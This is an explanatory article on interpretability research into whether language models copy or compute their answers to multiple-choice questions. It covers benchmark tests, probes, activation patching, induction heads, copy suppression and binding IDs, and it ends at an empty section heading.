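# Copying versus computing in language model answers to multiple-choice questions

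## What is the difference between copying an answer and computing it?

A language model is a program that takes a text and scores every possible next word, or piece of a word, by how well it would continue the text. Multiple-choice questions are a common way to test these models because they are easy to mark. The model produces one letter, and a script compares it with the answer key. But a model can reach the right letter in several ways, some of which involve no work on the question, so we should be careful about treating a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) as evidence that the model can do what the questions ask.

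The usual prompt lists the options under letters and stops where the answer should go:

```
A train leaves at 3:40 and the journey takes 50 minutes.
When does it arrive?
A. 4:20
B. 4:30
C. 4:40
D. 4:50
The correct answer is:
```

The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, but the evaluator ignores nearly all of those scores. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compare only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. This method always yields a letter, even if the model puts most of its probability on a word that is not an option. In early evaluations, the evaluator instead appended the text of each option to the question in turn and compared the scores. The letter format needs only one run per question, but it requires the model to name the right option as well as find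 it.

### Three steps to one letter

On the straightforward route, the model adds 50 minutes to 3:40, gets 4:30, finds that time in the second option, and outputs its letter, "B". Researchers call the link between an option's content and its letter symbol binding, and it can fail even when the arithmetic is right. For example, a model might get 4:30 but output "C". A model that miscalculates the time as 4:40 and matches it to the correct letter also outputs "C", so both errors get the same mark. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for looking inside models.

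If the prompt also states the arrival time, as in "A train leaves at 3:40, takes 50 minutes and arrives at 4:30," the options and the correct letter, "B", stay the same. But the question becomes a retrieval question, because the answer is already in the prompt. The model can find the time after "arrives at" and match it to an option without adding anything.

Researchers build test sets in which the prompt states the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues use items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow and three other colours as options. When they asked for the colour word instead of a letter, every model they tested got every item right, so a model that fails on the lettered version is failing at the format. However, a model may have learnt in training that corn is yellow, in which case it doesn't need the sentence in the prompt. To rule this out, Wong and colleagues replaced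 the named things with "this object", which can be any colour.

A model can also recall the content of an answer from training, instead of looking it up or working it out. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) switched models between recall and copying from the prompt by adding fixed vectors, called steering vectors, to the models' internal states. Interventions at various places in the input triggered copying, but switching a model back to recall was more fragile and depended on intervening at particular tokens.

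### Copying and computing, step by step

Copying means outputting a token by moving its identity from the prompt. Computing means working out the right answer from the question and its evidence, so that changing the evidence changes the choice. Both terms describe a single step better than a whole answer.

In the plain train question, the model has to compute the arrival time, 4:30. Although "4:30" appears in the list of options, nothing in the prompt marks it as the right answer. If the prompt states the arrival time, the model can copy it instead. Matching 4:30 to the second option takes a small computation, a comparison whose result has to change if 4:30 moves to the fourth line. Whether the model computed or copied the time, it can then copy the letter "B", which appears right beside 4:30 in the prompt.

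A model may copy its last token from an answer it has already computed, so we can infer little about the earlier work from the copying. A student who does a sum on scrap paper and copies the result onto the answer sheet has both computed and copied. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) describes something similar in small models that write out their arithmetic before answering. Across three models, the final answer matched the last number in the written working 96 to 97% of the time, and the match held for wrong answers too. When the experimenters cut the answer off the end of the working, the Qwen model (one of Alibaba's open models) still scored 29 percentage points higher than it did with no working, so the earlier steps contained something it could use. When they left those steps correct but put a wrong number where the answer had been, copying that number took precedence over finishing the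 sum.

The definition of computing is too loose, because a model's choice can follow the evidence without any computing. If the arrival time in the retrieval version of the train question is changed from 4:30 to 4:40, a model that merely repeats it will switch from "B" to "C". The test has to leave the answer out of the prompt and vary the facts from which it follows (the departure time and the length of the journey).

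A model can answer "B" without doing any arithmetic in four other ways. It may guess at random, which is right a quarter of the time when there are four options. It may favour "B" whatever the question, use a clue in the options to pick the correct one, or have seen this exact question with its answer during training.

### Tests that change the question

Anyone who can run a model can tell some of these routes apart by changing the prompt and checking which letter the model answers. The table starts from the version that gives the arrival time and lists the letter to expect from each of three imaginary models.

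| Change to the prompt | Model that works out the time | Model that repeats the given time | Model that always outputs "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| 4:20 and 4:30 trade places | A | A | B |
| Letters become Q, Z, R, X | Z | Z | no "B" to favour |
| Given arrival becomes 4:40 | B | C | B |
| Given arrival deleted | B | nothing to repeat | B |
| Given arrival deleted, journey becomes 60 minutes | C | nothing to repeat | B |

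Reordering the options can reveal a model's habit of choosing a particular letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues put the right content in each of the four positions and average the results, so a model that always outputs one letter scores exactly 25%. They also relabel the options with 1/2/3/4 and with arbitrary letters such as Q/Z/R/X, which tests symbol binding with labels that a model has rarely seen used this way. These changes can't distinguish a lookup from a calculation, as the identical letters in the first two columns show. They also can't rule out a clue in the wording of an option, because the clue moves with the option.

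Changing the evidence gets closer to testing how the model works out its answer, but the results need interpretation. If the model answers "C" after the arrival time is altered, it used the time it was given. It may still be able to add, because relying on the prompt is sensible, and models in the planted-number experiment did much the same when they had usable steps in front of them.

Deleting evidence can also mislead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of this test, in which the experimenter removes one token and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. No change is taken to mean that the token had no influence. But if the experimenter removes "50 minutes" from the retrieval version, the answer may well stay the same, either because the model never uses the journey time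 or because the given arrival time is enough without it.

The test in the bottom row of the table is the best of these, especially when repeated over many departure times and durations. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that good results on a finite set of tests do not establish which mechanism produced them. This is a real concern when the numbers are small. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied two-step sums of single digits and could not rule out that the model was using a memorised table of the possible combinations. Learning more requires examining the model's internal workings.

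### What is inside a transformer

These language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that Wiegreffe and colleagues examine closely, has 32 layers.

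At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts out as little more than the identity of the token at that position. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then writes the weighted mix of their information into the residual stream at the current position. One set of learned numbers determines where the head reads, and another determines what it passes on. To copy, a head must read from the right position and pass on the right information. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The MLP (multi-layer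 perceptron) works on each position separately, transforming the information already there and often adding facts stored in the model's weights.

In the train prompt, the model has to produce its letter at the final colon, a token that itself contains no information about trains. Attention heads must bring in whatever the model needs there, whether that is the two times, the chosen option or the letter "B".

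After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at that position by a table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logits of the four letters are 3 for "A", 5 for "B", and 2 each for "C" and "D". Counting only these four, "B" gets 81% of the probability, "A" 11%, and the others 4% each.

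Every component adds its output to the same stream, so researchers can split the logit of "B" into a sum of contributions from each head and each MLP, although a rescaling step complicates this slightly. This lets them identify which head raised "B". They can also use logits to find components that lower a letter's logit, an effect that is hard to see in probabilities already close to zero.

### Reading a state

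A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To look for the arrival time, researchers would run the model on thousands of timetable questions, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, label each record with the correct time, and train the probe on most of the records. If the probe then predicts the correct time for the rest, the recorded states contain enough information to recover it.

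A probe's success at detecting the time in a model's activations does not establish that the model worked out the time and is using it. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem and give several reasons for caution. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise, so a careful experimenter also trains it on randomly assigned labels and checks how much better it does on the real ones.

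A more specific problem in telling copying from computing is that the arrival time follows from two numbers in the question, so a state that holds only copies of 3:40 and 50 already contains a good deal of information about 4:30. Merin found that every token varied in the experiments left a trace at the last token of the prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. Merin proposes estimating how well a probe would do if it had only copies of the inputs, and counting only the real probe's performance above that baseline as a sign of combination.

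A probe can also fail to find information that is present in a model's states. Merin made sets of ten prompts that were identical except for one digit, so that any difference between their later states had to come from that digit. A probe on those differences identified the digit 79 to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth, compared with 10% by chance. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 12 to 27% of the time, and at most 52% after 45,000 training questions.

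Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training. This produces a ranking of tokens at each layer, and comparing the rankings shows how the prediction develops. The method works well in late layers. In earlier layers, the unembedding matrix may not fit the format of the states, so the ranking can be meaningless even when the state contains a lot of information.

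The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of format. It estimates how a change at a given layer would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over a thousand texts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 49. In the lens, 21 ranked highest first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. This is roughly what one would expect from a model doing the sum in order, and in patching experiments the same depths mattered for the answer. In its basic form, the lens picks up only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss "4:30" in any model that splits the time into several tokens.

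### Changing a state

Activation patching changes a model's internal states instead of only reading them. A researcher runs the model on two versions of the train question that it answers correctly, one with 4:30 under "B" and one with 4:30 under "A", and stores the internal states. The researcher then runs the "B" version again, but at one layer replaces the state at the final colon with the stored state from the "A" version, and the later layers compute from there. If the output changes to "A", the inserted state contained something that determines the letter. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers contain that information.

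Wong and colleagues report the result as a fraction called faithfulness. The two runs give different logits to the answer that belongs to the run supplying the patch, and faithfulness is the fraction of that gap that the patch closes. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on that logit, and 1 means it closed the gap completely.

The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment tests. Prompts that list the options in different orders test how the model gets from a time to a letter. To test the arithmetic, the prompts have to differ in the departure time or the length of the journey.

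Patching also shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its state. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to identify the country, which it never writes. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout found the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the entire state at that token with the state from a prompt about another country left the answer unchanged at every layer up to 20. The answer depended instead on the state at the city's name, where the same replacement in the early layers produced the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts.

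Gurnee and colleagues saw a related effect with passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in their lens both when the model was naming the language and when it was continuing the text. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Spanish with that of French, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model was therefore using the content visible in the lens to name the language, but not to continue the text.

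Patching can also mislead. The output may stay the same because the model holds the same information in a second place, or change because the patch carried over more than the experimenter intended. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Merin took only the part of the state that seemed to hold the result of a small sum and replaced it with the same part from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's result in 30% of pairs. But that part overlapped with the directions that encode a digit copied from the question, and when Merin removed the overlap, the figure fell to 2%.

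## How does a language model copy a token from its prompt?

An attention head copies a token if it reads from that token's position and writes the token's identity to its output. Different learned weights control the reading and the writing, so researchers can study them separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced this split in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied models with one or two layers and no MLPs, where they could trace every path from input to output.

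### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head uses learned matrices to turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, and reads most from the positions that match best. The value is the information it takes from a position it reads. If x_i is the residual stream at the current position and x_j the residual stream at some position up to it, the formulas that Ferrando and colleagues give amount to this:

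```
score(i, j)  = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d
weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / sum of e^score(i, k) over all k up to i
output(i)    = sum of weight(i, j) × (x_j W_V W_O) over all j up to i
```

Here d is the length of a query, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The second line applies the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities. The output matrix, W_O, converts the value back to the size of the residual stream.

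Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix gives the head's direct effect on the logits. If the position it reads holds only a token's identity, that effect depends only on the token and the attention weight. A table can therefore list the head's effects, with a row for each token it might read and a column for each token the model might output. In a copying head's table, the diagonal entries, where the row and column are the same token, are large and positive.

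The separation between reading and writing can make a head raise the wrong token. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a single head in a one-layer model raises "mind" after "keep ... in" and "bay" after "keep ... at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep ... in", because it reads "keep" in both cases and what it writes depends only on that word.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect. Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens for which the table returns logits in the same proportions, scaled by the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture raise their own logits as a group. A random table should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in a one-layer model 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues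 positive enough to count as copying.

A head can pass this test and still fail to copy some tokens. Here is an invented table for a vocabulary of two:

| Token the head reads | Change in logit of "cat" | Change in logit of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 | +2 |
| dog | −4 | +5 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet reading "cat" makes "cat" less likely. A table's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal (here, 4), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens make themselves more likely on average. Elhage and colleagues regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which resembles copying even though no particular token is copied.

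### The induction circuit

An attention head that copies the token it attends to must first find the right token. A one-layer model can do this using only learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. A two-layer model can also use how a token appeared earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head raises the logit of B.

To copy a token, an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the model splits the text "red ball, red" into four tokens. At "ball", the previous-token head reads the token before it and adds a mark to the residual stream that amounts to "preceded by red". It adds a similar mark at every other position. At the second "red", the induction head forms a query that matches the mark at "ball", so it reads "ball" and raises that token's logit.

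Suppose the matching position scores 6 and the other three score 1 each. Since e^6 is about 403 and e^1 is about 2.7, "ball" gets 403 / (403 + 3 × 2.7) of the attention, or about 98%.

| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score at the second "red" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | nothing before it | 1 | 0.7% |
| ball | preceded by "red" | 6 | 98.0% |
| , | preceded by "ball" | 1 | 0.7% |
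| red | preceded by "," | 1 | 0.7% |

The same scores would give "ball" much less attention in a long prompt. With a thousand other positions at a score of 1, it would get only 13% of the attention, and the gap between the scores would have to grow from 5 to almost 11 to bring it back to 98%.

The circuit needs two layers because "ball" and the second "red" have nothing in common until a head connects them, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. A and B don't need to be a familiar pair. When Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still found the token that had come next earlier in the sequence, so they were not relying on phrases memorized in training.

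### How much depends on induction heads?

Most later work uses the definition of an induction head from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a pruning experiment in which the ability to copy fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, even though those had the lowest copying scores. Nearly every head seems to copy a little, so a copying score alone doesn't identify induction heads, and the definition distinguishes them mainly by prefix matching.

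Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning, meaning that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, showed no such jump.

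The change was also visible in a passage from *Harry Potter*. Over the window, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which the text had already used. They also got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as one would expect from a copying mechanism, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key from the position before, which lets one head do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, they had no removal experiments and as few as 15 snapshots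 from training, so the evidence for those is correlational.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured something else and got a different answer. They tested 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on prompts with ten solved examples of a task followed by a new case. Besides induction heads, they studied function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert that average into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

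In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But function-vector heads still tended to score higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the best function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the induction heads sharply reduced accuracy. On the loss measure used by Olsson and colleagues, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

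I think these results are compatible, because repeating earlier text and working out what a set of examples has in common are different abilities. Answering a benchmark prompt that includes solved questions is closer to the second, and literal copying accounts for little of that ability in the larger models.

### How copying heads form

In the Pythia models, which were released with snapshots from all stages of training, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. They also consider that such heads may do both jobs at once, but removing function-vector heads that score low on induction still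 does damage, which fits poorly with that explanation.

To study why induction heads form, Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model on lists of items and labels. Each list ended with an item whose label the model had to supply. They proved that under idealised conditions, 19 numbers describe everything the model learns, whatever its size. In practice, only three of them grew large. One lets the model copy information from each item to the label after it, another lets it copy information from the matching label to the final item, and the third lets it output that label. Together they make up the induction circuit. The three always emerge in the same order, and the training time they need grows with the square of the list's length.

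Softmax may explain why the heads appear suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied only the previous-token half of the circuit, in a one-layer network that had to output the token before each position. With ordinary attention, the network spread its attention evenly until it had about 300 training sequences, then switched abruptly to the previous token. Without the softmax, it made the same change gradually. This is a toy setting. For models trained on real language data, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that final loss doesn't simply rise or fall with how early the heads emerge.

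The number of induction heads in a finished model also depends on how its developers built it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines models that start small and gain layers by duplication during training. In one with 3 billion parameters, the 12 strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying. In a test with short sequences, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters had 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The model with the copying component also copied random sequences better. Ordinary models seem to develop many induction heads because they need to copy a lot and have no dedicated component for it.

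### Copying a word or copying a concept

An induction head copies one token at a time, which is awkward for translation because a word and its equivalent may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, called concept heads, that carry a whole word or name. They identified them by looking for heads that raise the probability of a token two steps ahead. If a model is about to write "waxwing" as "w", "ax", "wing", a head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w" is probably carrying more than the next token. Concept heads tend to read the last token of a word, where models usually gather its meaning, whereas ordinary induction heads read the token they are about to copy.

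In Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense sequences but not translation. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms without affecting verbatim copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either kind of head can copy them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased. Llama-3-8b, given a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line version. The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in Pythia.

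The output of the concept heads isn't specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded these heads' output while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". The same experiment with function-vector heads changed the output language but not the word being translated, as expected if those heads represent the task.

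Calling this copying stretches the definition, since the Chinese word need not appear anywhere in the prompt. Only the token heads copy in the strict sense of moving a token's identity. A test for exact matches between the prompt and the answer would not detect the other route.

### Name movers and copy suppression

Most text contains several tokens that a model could copy, and the model has to raise the probability of one without raising the others. The standard test uses unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

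Near the end of the model, three heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took the early state at a name's position and passed it through each name mover's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Unlike the eigenvalue test, this test checks each name individually.

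Two other heads did the opposite and lowered the logit of the name they read. Wang and colleagues guessed that these might hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads across ordinary web text and found that it lowers a token's logit when the model is about to copy that token. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love" because it has just appeared. The head's query reflects that prediction, so the head reads the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

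McDougall and colleagues tested both where the head attends and what it outputs. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted token matched the key for the same token better than any other key. For 84.7%, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When they removed everything the head does except this behaviour, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

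Suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, partly because backup heads began to copy the name. The suppressing heads also suppressed the name less, since the name movers were no longer copying it. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the suppressing heads. A model may therefore depend heavily on a copying head in normal use and still answer correctly without it.

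### When copying comes before suppression

During training, a model can develop the ability to copy before the ability to suppress copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how three Pythia models performed on the Mary-and-John task during training. The models first chose between the names at random, then did worse than chance. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, was right only 32% of the time at step 2,000 but later reached near-perfect accuracy. All nine additional training runs of this size had the same dip. The dip was not visible in the model's overall loss, which kept falling throughout.

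Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some attention heads were pushing the models towards the wrong name by copying the repeated one. They selected a set of heads using one group of prompts, then tested them on other prompts by replacing their output at the last token with an average from prompts in which no name was repeated. This shifted the preference towards the right name in all three models and in a fourth, separately trained one. The heads' output at the last token was therefore favouring the wrong name, but not necessarily through copying, because the heads might raise the logit of a repeated name without carrying information about which name it is.

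Dahiya and Blondin also tested this by changing only what the heads had to copy. They kept "John" in both places in the prompt, but replaced the value vectors that the selected heads used at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name there. They didn't change the second "John" or the queries and keys that determine where the heads read. In all four models, the heads' support moved away from "John" and towards the substituted name. This is better evidence of copying than an attention pattern, which shows only where a head reads, or an eigenvalue, which describes an average over the vocabulary.

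The head that would later suppress the repeated name was almost inactive during the dip. In the smallest model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% a thousand steps later, and 93% at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final parameters into the model at step 2,000 and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%. The same change raised accuracy to 89% and 81% in the two larger models. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. One possibility is that suppression is useless until there is some copying to suppress.

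### How does a head's source get selected?

The name movers' copying matrices would output "John" as readily as "Mary", so Wang and colleagues had to look earlier in the model to explain why these heads read "Mary". At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Induction heads take part in this, but here their output points to the earlier position instead of predicting the next token. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers read less from "John". The recorded position influences these queries more than the name itself does.

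The model copies "Mary" only after a small computation has ruled out "John", and that computation can fail even when the copying mechanism is unchanged. Wang and colleagues split the example into two sentences and inserted a third between them, "Mary had a good day", so that Mary's name also occurred twice. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not itself the cause. The computation probably failed because both names now counted as repeated, though Wang and colleagues did not fully trace the failure.

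Heads that copy a name when the prompt states the answer, and correct letter heads, which copy the letter of the chosen option, explain how an answer reaches the output but not how the model selected it. If a correct letter head attends to "B" in the train question and raises that letter's logit, earlier layers must have supplied the query and keys that made "B" the best match. They may have done so by adding 50 minutes to 3:40, by finding 4:30 in the text, or through a bias towards the second option.

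## When the answer is stated in the prompt, does the model do more than copy it?

In the simplest retrieval questions, the prompt contains only one possible answer. If a prompt says that Einstein is my friend and asks for my friend's name, a single copying head would seem to be enough. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The study put 100 famous names, half of them one token long and half two, into five prompt templates. Four templates ask for a name that the prompt gives, such as the name on a badge. The fifth requires a choice, because it lists the name with an apple, a mouse and a flute and asks which is a person's name.

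### Which layers copy a name?

The first of their two interventions, which they call genie-in-a-bottle, gives the model access to the name in only a fixed window of layers. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt containing "Einstein" up to the start of the window, and save the state at the name's position.
2. Run the window's layers with that state in place, and save the resulting state at the last token.
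3. Insert the saved last-token state into a fresh run of a prompt with a placeholder instead of the name, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The other tokens can't attend to the name in any of these runs. If the model still outputs "Einstein", the last token must have attended to the name inside the window.

Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers never produced the name in the first half of the model, but often did around layer 20, in the second half. They succeeded less often around layer 24 and more often again near the end, so two separate groups of layers seem to extract the name.

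The second intervention, attention lobotomy, sets chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax. Blocking attention before the softmax would increase the remaining weights, which could itself change the answer. He and colleagues blocked attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time. This had little effect in the first half of the model and caused the most failures in the same two late groups, so those layers are necessary as well as sufficient.

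The first experiment's standard of success is looser than the paper's title suggests. It counts any name for the right person as correct, and it excludes prompts on which the model named the wrong person once the other tokens could no longer attend to the name. It therefore locates the layers that extract who the person is, which is slightly different from copying a token.

### What do the other tokens contribute?

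He and colleagues also let the last token attend to the name but blocked the other tokens in the prompt from doing so in every layer. If copying only required one head to read one position, this should have made no difference. But almost half the time, the model gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". "George" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training. This resembles the difference between token heads and concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found, though He and colleagues did not examine individual heads.

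In the friend and list templates, many answers were wrong. When asked which item was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". The late layers' attention to the name had dropped sharply in these templates, and when He and colleagues restored it to its normal level, nearly all answers named the right person again. Letting the context tokens attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also restored many exact copies.

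The context tokens mostly influence how the last token reads the name, rather than storing the name and passing it on. When He and colleagues blocked the last token from reading the name but let it read everything else, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a correct description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced more right answers, while a wrong description or "a human" did not help. From this, He and colleagues conclude that a fitting description can store the name. I'm not convinced, because a model that had no access to the name and guessed a famous physicist would show the same pattern.

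Copying therefore depends on earlier processing that directs the model's attention, even when the prompt contains only one name. This processing selects the right token to copy rather than working out an answer. Only the list template requires a small computation, because the model has to identify which item is a person. These results come from a single model and from names that were already very familiar to it.

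### How does a model keep track of what belongs to whom?

Most retrieval questions mention several people or things, and the model has to remember which facts go together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model can't have learned this pairing in training, so it has to represent it in its internal states.

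Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a label, called a binding ID, to both members of a pair. If k is the number of the pair, the states look like this:

```
state at the k-th person  = vector for the person  + person ID k
state at the k-th country = vector for the country + country ID k
```

When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second country IDs by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the IDs without changing the countries. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as if Alice now lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the people's IDs instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as it should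 if only the match matters. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

These experiments are good evidence of selection, because the intervention left both countries in the prompt and changed only which one the model used. The model then had to retrieve that country's capital from memory.

The IDs also work across tasks. With three pairs, IDs measured on sentences about people and the food they like gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 33% for chance. Multiple-choice questions may be an exception. Feng and Steinhardt tested Tulu-13B on film reviews, with "Positive" and "Negative" as lettered options placed before the review. They took the model's states at the end of "Negative" and at the following space from a prompt with the letters swapped. Inserting these states almost completely reversed the model's choices of letter, even though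 the tokens at those positions were the same in both prompts. The end of the option must therefore have held its letter directly, without a shared ID.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order is much of what distinguishes one ID from another. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes and looked for the directions in which the states at the box names varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes were arranged from first to last along one of these directions. Dai and colleagues call a box's position along it an ordering ID. It records that a box came second, for example, but not how many tokens preceded it.

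They then moved the state of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one prompt, Box Z held the coffee, followed by boxes with a stone, a map, a coat and so on. After one step the model put the stone in Box Z, and after two steps the map. The third step gave the map again, and the fourth skipped the coat and gave the next object, a string. The steps thus moved the model's answer along the list of objects, though somewhat unevenly. This, too, is evidence of selection, because the experiment changes which object the model picks without changing the objects. Order also seems to matter among answer options, since Wong and colleagues could read the winning option's position before its letter.

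*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a small set of directions that encode relations between the people and things in a text. Steering a model along these directions still changed its output after the experimenters reordered the text.

### Three routes to the same object

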